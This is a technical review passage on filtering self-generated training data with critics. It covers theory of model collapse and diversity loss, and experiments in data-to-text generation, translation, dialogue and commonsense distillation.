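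For a threshold filter, the divergence is −ln A. The pun critic accepted 26% of the human titles, which gives a divergence of 1.35, close to the bound of 1.31 for best-of-9 selection. A large divergence doesn't necessarily mean a loss of diversity, because divergence measures only how far a distribution has moved. For example, removing the bad reply with a 70% share gives a divergence of 1.20 but raises entropy.

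### Many rounds with one critic

Users of the image generator Midjourney typically receive four images for a prompt and choose one to enlarge, and the dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged images. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens if developers keep retraining a model on such choices. It assumes that a user sees K candidates and picks each with a probability proportional to e^r, where r is its score, or reward. The best candidate is therefore the most likely to be chosen, but it isn't always chosen. No output can become more than K times as likely in one round, so a small K slows the shift toward high-reward outputs. As K grows, the rule approaches graded selection with weights of e^r, as in the first table.

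Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average weight rises in each round by at least (K−1)/K times the variance of the weights, divided by the highest weight. Selection therefore raises the average only while outputs differ in score. In the three-output example, the variance starts at 0.84, so with a very large K the average must rise by at least 0.21 in the first round. It actually rises by 0.53. Over many rounds, the average approaches the highest weight and the variance approaches zero.

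The distribution that remains is the starting distribution restricted to the top-scoring outputs, provided that these had some probability at the start. The remaining outputs all have the same score, but they can still differ in content. If a thousand outputs tie for the top score, all of them remain in their original proportions, whereas only one remains if the critic gives every output a slightly different score. A critic that gives the top score to any program that passes its tests can therefore preserve much more variety than one that ranks the passing programs by elegance.

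Ferbach and colleagues tested this with points scattered around eight centres. All points within a set radius of one centre received the same top score, and beyond that radius the score fell with distance. According to the theorem, the surviving points should fill that disc rather than shrink to a single point. In the experiment, the model collapsed to the cluster around the chosen centre.

Outputs that differ in ways that matter must also tie in score. In another test, Ferbach and colleagues retrained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each round they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. When the score was a classifier's confidence that an image showed an aeroplane, aeroplanes came to dominate, as expected. When the score was the classifier's confidence in the most likely class for each image, the class proportions still became increasingly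 uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A critic can therefore reduce the diversity of subjects even if its score doesn't explicitly depend on the subject.

The long-run result is also sensitive to small errors in the scores. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) allows for raters who disagree with one another and are inconsistent themselves. Averaging each output's weight over this noise gives the same kind of limit as before. But if some outputs score just below the top, an arbitrarily small error in the scores can lead to a completely different set of survivors. Suppose two outputs have weights of 4 and 3.96. Only the first eventually survives, but an error of a little over 1% would make the second survive instead. This process is slow. The ratio between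 the two outputs takes about 70 rounds to double, so after a handful of rounds near-ties behave much like true ties.

### Mixing in real data

Developers rarely train on filtered outputs alone. If half of each round's data comes from the original distribution in the three-output example, the shares settle at 38.2%, 26.3% and 35.5% instead of moving towards 100% for C. The average weight rises from 1.60 to 2.33, and entropy is also higher than at the start, at 1.57 bits. Adding the original data in every round therefore prevents the collapse, but it also prevents much of the possible gain in quality.

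Ferbach and colleagues proved that a large enough share of real data limits the drift. Let K be the number of candidates per choice and λ the ratio of filtered to real data. If λ is below 1/(K−1), the divergence from the real data never exceeds −ln(1 − λ(K−1)). With four candidates, the limit is 0.41 when filtered outputs make up 10% of the data and 1.39 when they make up 20%. At 25% the limit becomes infinite, so the theorem gives no guarantee. In the CIFAR-10 test based on classifier confidence, the classes stayed roughly balanced when filtered images made up one third of the mixture, while the average score rose and then levelled off.

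Zhao and colleagues added that under the same condition, the process settles on a single distribution and small scoring errors have only small effects. For a finite K and less real data than the condition requires, they did not determine whether the process settles. With a very large K, as in the example above, any positive share of real data is enough if the top-scoring outputs occur in that data.

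### Critics that make mistakes

These theorems take the critic's scores as the goal, but a score is usually an imperfect guide to quality. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, asked how good a critic must be when each input has a correct answer. Suppose a generator gives the wrong answer with probability p, and the critic keeps a share φ of the correct answers and a share ψ of the wrong ones. Correct answers outnumber wrong ones in the filtered data if p is below

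1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

Feng and colleagues call this the breakdown point. Their student is a simple classifier that chooses between two labels. With unlimited data, its accuracy reaches 100% if the generator's error rate is below the breakdown point and falls to 0% if the rate is above it.

Without filtering, the breakdown point is 50%. A critic that keeps 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones raises it to 75%, so a generator that is wrong 60% of the time could still train a perfect classifier. This all-or-nothing result depends on the kind of student. A generative student that reproduced the same filtered data exactly would be right 67% of the time, up from the generator's 40%, but it would also reproduce the wrong answers the critic kept.

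Feng and colleagues then trained a small neural network to compute the eigenvalues of matrices, a task with one correct answer. The network's answer was within 1% of the correct one for 20.2% of matrices. At least one of its 50 leading candidates was that close for 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate it gave the highest probability was that close for only 19.2%. The network could often produce a good answer but not pick it out, and an outside critic should be most useful in that situation.

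The results supported this. Without a critic, a student trained on 10 million of the network's answers did worse than the network itself, which had trained on 200,000 correct examples. With a perfect critic, accuracy nearly doubled. Students began to outperform the original network when the breakdown point reached about 0.65, which corresponds to a critic that passes every correct answer and about half of the wrong ones. The theory predicts a threshold close to the network's error rate. Feng and colleagues consider 0.65 close, but the error rate was about 80%. The gap probably arises because wrong eigenvalues can be wrong in many different ways, so correct answers can have the most influence without being a majority.

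A second test, on news summaries, showed that a stronger model isn't always a better critic. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on an eighth of a dataset of articles with human-written summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. They compared several ways of choosing summaries for training:

- A perfect critic kept the summaries that shared the most words with the human versions. With an eighth of the summaries, its student beat a model trained on the entire human-written set.
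- Llama 2 kept the summaries to which it gave the highest probability, and its student beat the original generator.
- Llama 3, which wrote better summaries than Llama 2 by the same word-overlap measure, also kept those to which it gave the highest probability. Its student did about as well as one trained on a random selection.

Feng and colleagues could have predicted this before training, because their estimated breakdown point for Llama 3 was also lower. A critic's usefulness depends on how well it separates a particular generator's good outputs from its bad ones, and its skill at writing is a poor guide to that. The researchers suggest that Llama 2 succeeded by favouring examples that were easy to learn, drawn from many more articles than it had trained on. If so, some of the improvement came from a change in the mix of articles. The test measured only word overlap with the human summaries,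 so it doesn't show whether the student's summaries became more like one another.

A critic may also be biased, meaning its errors all point in the same direction. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed this case in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* using linear regression, where the student estimates the coefficients of an equation from noisy examples. The critic has its own estimate of the coefficients and accepts examples that roughly agree with it. Filtering reduces the random error in the student's estimate but moves that estimate towards the critic's.

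In a single round, whether the reduction in random error from filtering outweighs the critic's bias depends on the amount of real data. For one coefficient, the squared error from n real examples is roughly 1/n, in units of the noise. Suppose filtering reduces random error by a factor of 0.64, the student trains on 1,000 filtered examples, and the critic's bias shifts the student's estimate by 0.04. Ignoring a smaller term in the formula, the squared error falls from 0.0100 to about 0.0088 if the generator learned from 100 real examples. If it learned from 1,000, the squared error rises from 0.001 to about 0.003 with the same critic.

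Over many rounds, the student's estimate converges to the critic's, as long as the number of filtered examples keeps growing. A stricter critic speeds up convergence but doesn't change the final estimate. A slightly biased critic can therefore improve the student at first and harm it later, so the best time to stop may be well before the student stops changing.

Yi and colleagues observed a similar pattern with handwritten digits. Starting from a generator trained on 500 real images, they kept the 10% of generated images that a critic judged most realistic, selecting separately for each digit so that the easy ones wouldn't dominate. After 40 rounds, the generator scored 21.17 on a measure of distance from real images (lower is better), compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on 60,000 real images. Without a critic, quality deteriorated badly, and with critics trained on less data, progress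 stopped early or reversed. They attribute the plateau partly to the critic, which disproportionately rejected the kinds of image that were hard to generate. Their regression model can't represent this loss of diversity because, as they acknowledge, it reduces quality and diversity to a single distance.

### More than one critic

Sometimes different people or programs choose the training examples, and some may be trying to make the student fail. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, considered a company that pays people to pick bad outputs on a competitor's platform. For large K, each output's growth factor is a weighted average of its factors under honest and hostile selection. The average honest score still rises if honest and hostile scores are positively correlated. If they are negatively correlated, the average may rise or fall,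 and adding real data isn't a sufficient defence.

In the three-output example, suppose hostile users apply the weights in reverse, 4 to 2 to 1. The first round still improves average quality unless hostile users make more than about 63% of the choices. Honest users have the advantage because the best output starts out rare, so its share can grow the most.

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) used the same equation in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* to show that disagreement between critics can preserve diversity. For each training example, their procedure picks one of two critics at random, the first with probability q, and that critic chooses among the candidates. Each critic therefore selects a fixed share of the training data, even if the outputs it scores highly have become rare.

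In a simple example, a generator produces one output with 90% probability and another with 10%. One critic weights them 10 to 1, the other weights them 1 to 10, and each makes half of the choices from a large pool. The first output's share falls to 73% after one round, 59% after two and 53% after three, approaching 50% with further rounds. Either critic alone would have eliminated one output.

The proof requires several conditions:

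- Scores are bounded, and the outputs that score near the top for one critic don't overlap with those for the other.
- Both groups have some probability at the start.
- All other outputs have a combined growth factor below 1 in every round, so they die out.
- Each critic gives the other's group much lower scores than its own.

Under these conditions, almost all the probability ends up in the two groups, and the first group's share stays close to q. How close depends on the gap in scores. For example, if q is 0.5 and "near the top" means within 0.25 of the highest score, the share must end up between 46% and 54% when the gap is 3, but the theorem doesn't rule out collapse when the gap is 1.

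The condition on other outputs excludes good compromises. Suppose both critics give a third output a weight of 5. Once the first two outputs have equal shares, the average weight under each critic is 5.5, so the third output's share shrinks. With a weight of 6, its share would grow and it could displace them both. Combining the critics by multiplying their weights also changes the outcome. The compromise would then have a weight of 25 and each of the original outputs 10, so the compromise would eventually displace them. Preserving two groups therefore requires alternating the critics.

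Falahati and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with critics that each favoured a different class. Entropy over the ten classes, in natural-log units with a maximum of 2.30, was 0.03 with one critic, 1.10 with two balanced critics and 1.69 with five. Image quality also improved. In a test with the language model GPT-2, two critics favoured texts of different lengths, and the model's outputs stayed more varied in length when those lengths were further apart.

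The unbalanced CIFAR-10 results fit the theory less well. When one of two critics made 30% of the choices, entropy was only 0.04, so nearly all the images belonged to one class. Two well-separated groups with shares of 30% and 70% would have an entropy of 0.61. One possible explanation is that the critics chose from too few candidates. With K candidates per choice, an output's share can grow at most K-fold in a round, so a critic that makes 30% of the choices can multiply the share of its rare favourites by at most 0.3 × K. With two candidates, that limit is 0.6, so the favourites shrink each round and eventually disappear. A minority critic may therefore need a large pool of candidates to have any lasting influence.

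### What real training changes

Most of these results assume that the student can represent any distribution and that training fits the filtered distribution exactly. Ferbach and colleagues drop the first assumption in only one theorem, which doesn't include a critic. Real training breaks both assumptions, and the resulting errors don't all go in the same direction.

A real training set is a finite sample, so rare outputs can vanish by chance. An output with a probability of one in a thousand has a 37% chance of being absent from 1,000 examples, and a student that fitted those examples exactly would never produce it. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) describes this permanent loss of rare outputs as the late stage of model collapse, the deterioration that can follow repeated training on generated data. A threshold filter that in theory changes nothing after the first round could therefore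 keep reducing variety in practice. Such losses cannot accumulate when a student is trained only once on a teacher's filtered output, as researchers did with commonsense statements written by GPT-3.

A neural network with limited capacity stores what it learns in shared parameters, so training on one accepted output also changes the probability of similar ones. The network can therefore produce good outputs that weren't in the data, which exact reweighting can't do. It can also keep producing rejected outputs that resemble accepted ones, or stop producing an unusual output that resembles no others. Short fine-tuning may move the student only partway to the filtered distribution, which would delay both the gains and the narrowing.

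The theorems also assume that the student learns from its own outputs, not those of other models. In *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) found that models trained on one another's outputs become more alike even without a critic.

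## Experiments in data-to-text generation, translation and dialogue

Theory can only suggest what filtering will do, because real students don't fit their training data exactly. The most informative experiments compare a filtered student with both an unfiltered control of equal size and a student trained on human examples alone. Between 2019 and 2024, researchers ran several such comparisons with sequence-to-sequence models. A critic helped most where human examples were scarce and the generator's mistakes were easy to detect, and in some cases it added almost nothing. The few studies that measured diversity found that it fell, changed little or, in dialogue, rose.

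### A critic trained on artificial errors

A voice assistant often holds its answer as structured data, which a model then puts into words. The data might indicate that the user asked about wearing a jacket, that the answer is no, and that the reason is warm weather. These elements combine in thousands of ways, and paying people to write a response for every combination would be expensive. In *Improving Compositional Generalization with Self-Training for Data-to-Text Generation*, Mehta, Rao and colleagues (2021) tested whether self-training could help a model handle combinations that have no human-written response.

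The weather dataset contains 4,690 distinct structures. In the hardest setting, the student model, a small version of Google's T5 language model, first trained on one human-written response for each of 250 structures. It then generated responses for about 24,000 other inputs. A critic scored these responses from roughly 0 to 1, and those scoring above 0.99 were added to the training data for the next round.

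The critic was BLEURT, a neural network that predicts how people would rate a text. To teach it to judge whether a response fits its input, Mehta and colleagues used the human responses as good examples and made bad ones in six ways:

- pairing an input with the response to a similar input
- presenting the input itself, a stilted template text, as the response
- swapping words
- repeating phrases
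- dropping phrases
- changing digits, so that a high of 74 became 78

The critic therefore needed no human work beyond the responses already collected. Training on the second kind of error taught it to reject outputs that copied the input. Such copying probably limited the performance of the pun apprentice trained on unfiltered data.

For the unfiltered student, the researchers randomly sampled as many machine-written responses as the critic had accepted. The table gives the percentage of responses whose structure exactly matched the input, for structures absent from the human training examples.

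| Structures with a human response | No self-training | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 29.83 | 31.37 | 43.68 |
| 500 | 46.58 | 49.91 | 55.30 |
| 750 | 54.02 | 54.19 | 58.89 |
| 1,000 | 55.64 | 60.09 | 62.48 |

The critic's advantage over random selection shrank from 12.3 points to 2.4 as the number of human examples increased, probably because a better generator makes fewer mistakes for the critic to remove. A second dataset, covering services such as banking and travel, gave a similar result. With the fewest human examples, the student got at least one detail wrong in 19.93% of responses about unfamiliar services. Unfiltered self-training reduced this to 15.96%, and filtered self-training to 5.39%.

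Self-training worked better with a better critic. When Mehta and colleagues trained the critic on 1,000 structures but left the generator with 250, accuracy on unseen structures rose from 43.68% to 47.44%. The two critics accepted almost the same number of responses over two rounds (18,912 and 18,793), so the improvement came from which responses they accepted. The extra human examples were still more useful for training the generator directly, since a generator trained on all 1,000 structures reached 55.64% without any self-training.

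Human ratings of the weather responses improved less than the automatic scores. On unseen structures, raters scored accuracy at 0.79 for the student without self-training and 0.80 for the filtered student, though grammar and naturalness improved slightly. On the second dataset, rated accuracy rose from 0.72 to 0.86 and naturalness barely changed. The raters didn't score the unfiltered student, so these figures don't show how much of the change came from the critic and how much from self-training.

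The gains also concern new inputs rather than original outputs. The student learned to describe combinations of facts it hadn't seen before, but it could do so in stock phrases. None of the six artificial errors would teach a critic to prefer fresh wording, and the main results don't include a measure of diversity.

Another weakness of artificial errors is that they may be easier to spot than a model's real mistakes. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Training with Pseudo-Label Scorer for Aspect Sentiment Quad Prediction*, raised this problem for a model that extracts opinions from customer reviews. They had people choose the best of four model-generated labels for each sentence, and trained the critic on those choices. Its accuracy on laptop reviews was 68%, compared with 61% for a critic trained without such comparisons. Replacing the people with ChatGPT, and using about twice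 as many examples, gave 69%.

### Self-training without a critic

In translation, keeping every machine-translated example can work well. He et al. found in preliminary tests that doing so worked at least as well as the alternatives they tried, and their model improved over three rounds without a filter. Two features of their method limit the harm from bad translations. The student trains on machine translations first and human ones last, so the human examples can correct errors it has picked up, and the researchers add noise during training.

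Their starting model, trained on 100,000 English–German sentence pairs, scored 15.6 BLEU. One round of self-training raised this to 17.5. Much of the gain depended on dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. When the researchers turned dropout off while the student model trained on machine translations, the score was only 16.3. When they kept dropout and also deleted, masked and shuffled words in the English sentences, the score reached 19.3. After three rounds, this noisy version was more than 6 points above the starting model, about twice the gain from ordinary self-training.

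Noise trains the student to give the same translation for slightly different versions of a sentence, which makes its answers to similar inputs more alike. A wrong answer may then move towards the right answers around it. He et al. illustrated this with a network that adds two numbers below 100. After training on 250 sums, its answers were off by 7.6 on average. Self-training reduced the error to 6.2, and self-training with the two numbers randomly swapped reduced it to 4.5. The same smoothing can spoil a right answer surrounded by wrong ones, but on balance it corrected mistakes that a critic could only have removed by discarding their inputs too.

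In *Joint Speech Transcription and Translation*, Gheini, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) found little benefit from filtering in a direct comparison on speech translation. They trained a model to transcribe English recordings and translate them. A common fault was looping, where the model keeps repeating a phrase, so they kept only the 90% of outputs whose transcripts had the most plausible length for the recording.

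| Training method | German BLEU, first round | German BLEU, best round | Chinese BLEU, first round | Chinese BLEU, best round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered self-training | 23.8 | 24.5 | 29.4 | 30.7 |
| Filtered by length | 24.2 | 24.5 | 29.8 | 30.7 |
| Unfiltered, with longer human examples | 24.9 | 24.9 | 30.1 | 30.9 |

The starting model scored 22.8 for German and 28.7 for Chinese. Filtering sped up the improvement but didn't raise the best score. Even a filter that used the lengths of the correct transcripts, which would be unavailable in practice, reached only 24.7 for German and 30.5 for Chinese. Joining short human examples into longer ones worked slightly better than either filter, because the model learned to handle long recordings before it generated any training data.

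Training on machine translations can also make a student model more stable without any critic. In *Pseudo-Label Training and Model Inertia in Neural Machine Translation*, Hsu, Currey and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of models that differed only in their random seed. For English to German, two ordinary models gave identical translations for 14% of sentences. Adding machine translations of the same source sentences to the training data raised this to 28%. The students' translations also changed less when spelling mistakes were added to the input.

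A model that is stable in this sense can still reliably produce the same bad translation. Spelling mistakes reduced the quality of English-to-German translations slightly more for the students than for the ordinary model. Retraining did cause fewer setbacks for the students, at least in some languages. Two professional annotators agreed that 18% of the ordinary model's German translations had become worse after retraining, compared with 7.4% of the students'. For Japanese, the figure was about 15% for both.

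Hsu and colleagues attribute the stability to simpler training data. A model tends to translate the same word in fewer ways than human translators do. They measured this variety as the entropy of word translations in the training data. Adding machine translations lowered it from 3.74 to 3.54 for translation out of English. Students were about as stable with a weak teacher as with a strong one, so better translations can't be the main cause.

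Some variety therefore disappears before a critic rejects anything, which is another reason to include an unfiltered control.

### Stricter filters and lost inputs

Translation researchers have unusually good critics because their field has collected many human ratings of translations. Quality-estimation models, trained on these ratings, score a translation against its source sentence, without a reference translation. They can therefore filter machine translations or large collections of human translations, which often contain mismatched sentence pairs.

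Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models*, used the quality-estimation model COMET-QE to rank 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs and over 40 million English–French pairs. They then fine-tuned T5 on different numbers of top-ranked pairs. The best results came from the top 500,000 English–German pairs (11%) and the top 300,000 English–French pairs (less than 1%). Compared with training on all the data, filtering raised BLEU from 35.0 to 35.5 for one language pair and from 31.5 to 35.6 for the other. Random subsets did slightly worse than the full data in both cases, so the gains came from the selection.

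XLM-R, a multilingual language model, was a poor critic. When Ramos and colleagues used it to select pairs by comparing the two sentences in each, BLEU in the second case fell to 25.0, about six points below random selection. They measured only quality, so the results don't show whether such strict filtering made the translations less varied.

When a student trains on its own translations, a fixed threshold filters out fewer of them as the student improves. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Le Paine, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) instead raises the threshold in steps. In the Grow stage, the model writes many translations of each sentence and a reward model scores them. In the Improve stage, the model trains on the translations above a threshold, then on smaller and smaller sets as the threshold rises. Several Improve steps can reuse the same translations,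 so the model doesn't have to generate new ones for each step.

ReST improved translation on both automatic metrics and human ratings. But the human raters ranked its variants differently from the reward model, so a higher score from the critic didn't always mean a better translation.

Raising the threshold in steps makes the model train more often on translations with higher scores. With thresholds of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, it trains once on a translation that scores 0.75 and three times on one that scores 0.95. In theory, ReST can therefore keep shifting the model towards the translations the critic scores highest after a fixed threshold would have stopped having any effect.

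Higher thresholds also skew the data further towards easy inputs. Suppose a model writes ten translations of each sentence, and 60% pass the filter for an easy sentence but only 5% for a hard one. The easy sentence contributes 12 times as many examples on average. If a stricter threshold lowers the pass rates to 30% and 1%, the easy sentence contributes 30 times as many, and the hard sentence has a 90% chance of contributing none.

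*R3S* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with a similar loss of hard inputs in translating mathematics problems. It begins with an example of an ordinary translation critic failing. One translation changed "parallelogram" to "quadrilateral", which removed a fact needed to solve the problem, but COMET, a widely used learned metric, scored it higher than a correct translation (0.872 against 0.831).

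R3S instead has the model try to solve each translated problem several times, and rewards the translation if at least one answer is right. If every answer is wrong, the translation may be bad, or the model may be unable to solve the problem. Liu and colleagues therefore train translation only on problems that the model can reliably solve in English. This reduced the share of good translations that went unrewarded from 31.3% to 5.2%.

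The filter's drawback is that it removes the hardest problems from translation training. To bring them back, R3S keeps training the model to solve the full set of problems in English, so that more of them pass the filter as the model improves. On a multilingual mathematics benchmark, R3S scored 3 to 6 percentage points higher than a version without the filter. That version also lacked the hints R3S gives on problems the model can solve only in English, so the comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect.

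Earlier translation research used learned metrics as filters, but since 2025 researchers have increasingly used them as rewards in reinforcement learning. In a common version, the model writes several translations of a sentence, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. A hard sentence can still contribute to training even if all its translations are mediocre, as long as some score higher than others.

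Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extend this approach in *PEGRL* by having the model revise its own drafts. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to translate from English to Finnish. On a metric not used in the reward, it scored 45.9 before training, 61.3 with an earlier reinforcement-learning method and 69.4 with PEGRL. Copying was a concern here too, so a revision that left the draft unchanged earned no reward unless the draft's estimated quality was at least 0.95.

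### Evidence of narrowing

Mehta et al., Gheini et al. and Ramos et al. measured the quality of outputs but not their diversity, and Hsu et al. measured variety only in the training data. Evidence of narrowing therefore has to come from other experiments, which suggest several causes.

A critic can favor easy examples. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the review sentences with the highest scores had good labels but were often too simple to teach the model much, so they discarded the top of the ranking as well as the bottom. They kept examples between the top 10% and the top 40% for restaurant reviews, and between the top 20% and the top 50% for laptop reviews. Because the sentences are inputs and the labels are outputs, this is direct evidence of a narrower range of inputs rather than outputs, though it could still limit what a student model learns to produce.

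Training a model on its own text can also reduce diversity. Feng, Yi and colleagues (2023) tried to repair this loss in *KEST*. They trained models to write film reviews with a chosen sentiment and news texts on a chosen topic, starting with only 3% to 5% of the labelled examples. Their comparison included three students. The first trained on its own unfiltered text. The second also trained on real text labelled by a classifier. The third did the same, but used only generated text selected according to a classifier's confidence and uncertainty. In the table, accuracy is how well outputs match the requested sentiment or topic, and lower self-BLEU means greater diversity.

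| Student | Accuracy, reviews | Self-BLEU, reviews | Accuracy, news | Self-BLEU, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No self-training | 75.35 | 66.97 | 87.70 | 43.77 |
| Own text, unfiltered | 70.27 | 66.69 | 86.36 | 46.41 |
| Own text with noise, plus real text | 89.73 | 66.84 | 89.70 | 47.95 |
| Selected own text, plus real text | 90.06 | 67.61 | 90.52 | 47.69 |
| KEST | 91.77 | 66.60 | 91.94 | 42.10 |

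Self-training without the critic made the news texts more alike but left the reviews about as varied as before. The student trained on text selected by the critic was slightly less diverse than the third student on reviews and slightly more diverse on news, though not enough to reverse the loss of variety there. Its accuracy was less than one point higher on both. Most of the improvement in accuracy came with the addition of real text.

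According to the analysis in *KEST*, ordinary training on self-generated text heavily penalises a student model for giving a low probability to anything its predecessor wrote, so the student stays close to its predecessor and explores little. KEST instead represents texts as lists of numbers and trains the student's outputs to resemble the predecessor's as a group, while rewarding distance between individual outputs. It also trains the student on the predecessor's probabilities for each word, which carry more information than a single finished text.

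Human raters rated KEST slightly higher for novelty than the student trained on selected text, at 3.48 against 3.40 for reviews and 4.54 against 4.43 for news. The paper marks neither difference as statistically significant. The evidence that KEST restores diversity is therefore stronger for wording than for perceived novelty.

Best-of-K selection produced mixed results in an experiment on short English sentences. In *Best Student Forcing*, Sauder, Hu and colleagues (2020) had a generator write a batch of sentences and trained it on the one that a group of critic models scored as most realistic. They also kept training the critics to distinguish real sentences from generated ones. The generator wrote without any input, so this wasn't a sequence-to-sequence task, but the researchers measured diversity directly.

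The effect of selection depended on the starting model. With an ordinary language model, the number of different four-word sequences in 10,000 sentences rose slightly, from 53,600 to 53,900, but BLEU fell from 0.687 to 0.671. With a variational autoencoder, which generates text from a compressed code, the count fell from 53,200 to 51,600 and BLEU rose from 0.613 to 0.632. In both cases, quality and diversity moved in opposite directions. When Sauder and colleagues compared models across a range of temperatures, the ordinary language model gave the best trade-off between the two, so by that test selection had no advantage over changing the temperature.

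They also found that choosing the best of 64 sentences worked less well than choosing the best of 16. They attribute this to the critics' scores being an unreliable guide to quality. A larger pool is more likely to contain a sentence that such a critic wrongly rates highly.

Extra training data can also increase diversity, particularly if people wrote the text. van der Lee, Castro Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Data-to-Text Generation Based on Small Datasets*, reversed the usual procedure by collecting human-written texts that had no matching data and using a model to extract the data from them. The student therefore trained on machine-made inputs and human-written outputs, and its own outputs became better and more diverse. A second method, which replaced words in existing texts with similar ones, also increased diversity but left quality about the same.

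### Dialogue filters that increase diversity

Early neural chatbots gave the same bland replies, such as "I don't know", to many different questions, because such replies are common in recorded conversation and fit almost any context. Filtering was unusually helpful for these chatbots because a critic could remove their most frequent outputs, whereas most critics remove errors wherever they occur.

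*Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering* (Csáky, Purgai and Recski, 2019) filters conversational training data by entropy. For each reply, the researchers computed the entropy of the utterances that came before it. A reply that follows only one question has an entropy of zero, while "I don't know" has an entropy of 3 bits if it follows eight different questions equally often. In some versions they removed exchanges with high-entropy replies, and in others they removed exchanges with prompts that had drawn many different replies. Some versions also grouped utterances with similar meanings, so that generic replies could be detected despite small changes in wording.

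They compared the resulting chatbots on 17 measures and concluded that the filtered data led to more diverse replies and better conversations. The filter needed no human labels. It also evaluated each reply against the whole collection, so unlike most critics it could detect repetition.

In *Better Conversations by Modeling, Filtering, and Optimizing for Coherence and Diversity*, Xu, Dušek, Konstas and Rieser (2018) filtered film subtitles by a different rule. They used word vectors to measure how close a reply was in meaning to the preceding conversation, and kept the pairs that matched well. Generic replies have little to do with any particular conversation, so this rule tends to remove them. Their chatbot produced more coherent and more diverse replies than competing models, but they had also changed its design, so the improvement can't be attributed to the filter alone.

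Both results are consistent with reweighting, in which removing a dominant bad output raises entropy. The coherence rule could still reduce variety, for instance by rejecting a witty change of subject. Both groups filtered conversations between people or scripted characters, so their chatbots learned from human writing throughout. A chatbot trained on its own filtered replies could still become repetitive.

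## Distilling a large model through a critic

In the dialogue experiments, the filter could only choose among conversations that people had already written. A large language model can write new examples on demand, and training a smaller model on these examples is called distillation. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) added a critic to this process to build a model of everyday cause and effect.

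Each training example joins an event to an inference, such as "X starts running, so X gets in shape". The language model GPT-3 generated 165,000 events. A smaller version then generated ten inferences per event for each of seven relations, such as what X needed beforehand or what might prevent the event. This produced about 11.6 million statements, and removing duplicates and fragments left 6.46 million. The researchers put the cost at about $6,000, compared with $40,000 for an older collection of 600,000 statements written by people.

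The critic was RoBERTa-Large, a language model that the researchers trained to classify statements as acceptable or not. People judged 10,000 of GPT-3's statements, one person per statement. The researchers trained the critic on 8,000 of these judgements and used the rest for tuning and testing.

### The critical teacher

West and colleagues call GPT-3 on its own the "loose teacher" and GPT-3 combined with the critic the "critical teacher". The critical teacher produces a statement x with a probability proportional to

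P(x) × A(x)

where P(x) is GPT-3's probability of writing x, and A(x) is 1 if the critic accepts x and 0 if it doesn't. In practice nobody computes the product. The researchers sample from GPT-3 and delete what the critic rejects.

This is a threshold filter, which in theory keeps accepted outputs in their original proportions. But West and colleagues had already removed duplicates, so an inference that GPT-3 repeated for the same event and relation counted only once. The student's training data therefore didn't reflect GPT-3's original proportions, and some of its variety came from deduplication, not from the critic.

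The critic caught two kinds of mistake. Some events or inferences were odd in themselves, such as a person having a fire in the bath. Others made sense separately but not together, as when X can't find a shirt and is therefore wearing one. The researchers compared how much each kind mattered using average precision, which reflects how well a critic ranks acceptable statements above unacceptable ones. Random ranking scored 79.3, a critic given only the event scored 86.2, and the full critic scored 94.0. GPT-3's own probabilities ranked statements less well than the trained critic did, so the human judgements added information that the generator lacked.

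### Stricter cutoffs and the student's quality

The critic gives each statement a confidence score, and the researchers tried several cutoffs. Three raters judged each statement in samples from the resulting corpora. The student models were copies of GPT-2 XL, which is about a hundredth the size of GPT-3. Raters judged the students' inferences for 1,000 new inputs. A statement counts as dissimilar if its wording doesn't overlap too much with that of other inferences for the same event and relation.

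| Corpus | Statements (millions) | Accepted by raters | Student's inferences accepted | Dissimilar statements (millions) | Dissimilar share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.6 | 86.8% | 81.5% | 0.56 | 93% |
| GPT-3, unfiltered | 6.5 | 78.5% | 78.4% | 4.38 | 68% |
| GPT-3, filtered | 5.1 | 88.4% | – | 3.68 | 72% |
| GPT-3, filtered | 4.4 | 91.5% | 82.9% | 3.25 | 74% |
| GPT-3, filtered | 3.0 | 95.3% | – | 2.33 | 78% |
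| GPT-3, filtered | 2.5 | 96.4% | 87.5% | 2.00 | 80% |

The strictest filter raised the student's acceptance rate by 9.1 points, or about five standard errors. West and colleagues didn't train a student on a random sample of equal size, but that matters little for quality, since the filtered students improved despite having much less data. GPT-3, the teacher, scored 73.3% on the same inputs. The student trained without a critic beat it by 5.1 points, and the best student beat it by 14.2. The researchers suggest that the student benefited from specialising in one kind of knowledge.

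The corpus's acceptance rate rose by 17.9 points, but the student's rose by only about half as much. The student learned from events written by GPT-3 but was tested on events written by people, which may explain part of the gap.

At the strictest cutoff, the critic removed about 94% of the unacceptable statements, but also more than half of the acceptable ones. Multiplying the dataset's size by its acceptance rate gives about 5.1 million acceptable statements before filtering and 2.4 million after. In the final step, which cut the dataset from 3.0 to 2.5 million statements, roughly nine in ten of the discarded statements were acceptable.

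Discarding this much data is practical when a generator can write in bulk, and it also makes the choice of generator less important. West and colleagues repeated the filtering on a small scale with two weaker language models and with the human-written collection, training a separate critic for each. Across these three sources and GPT-3, acceptance rates ranged from 65% to 84% before filtering and from 85% to 91% after each critic had discarded half of its corpus.

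### Does filtering hurt diversity?

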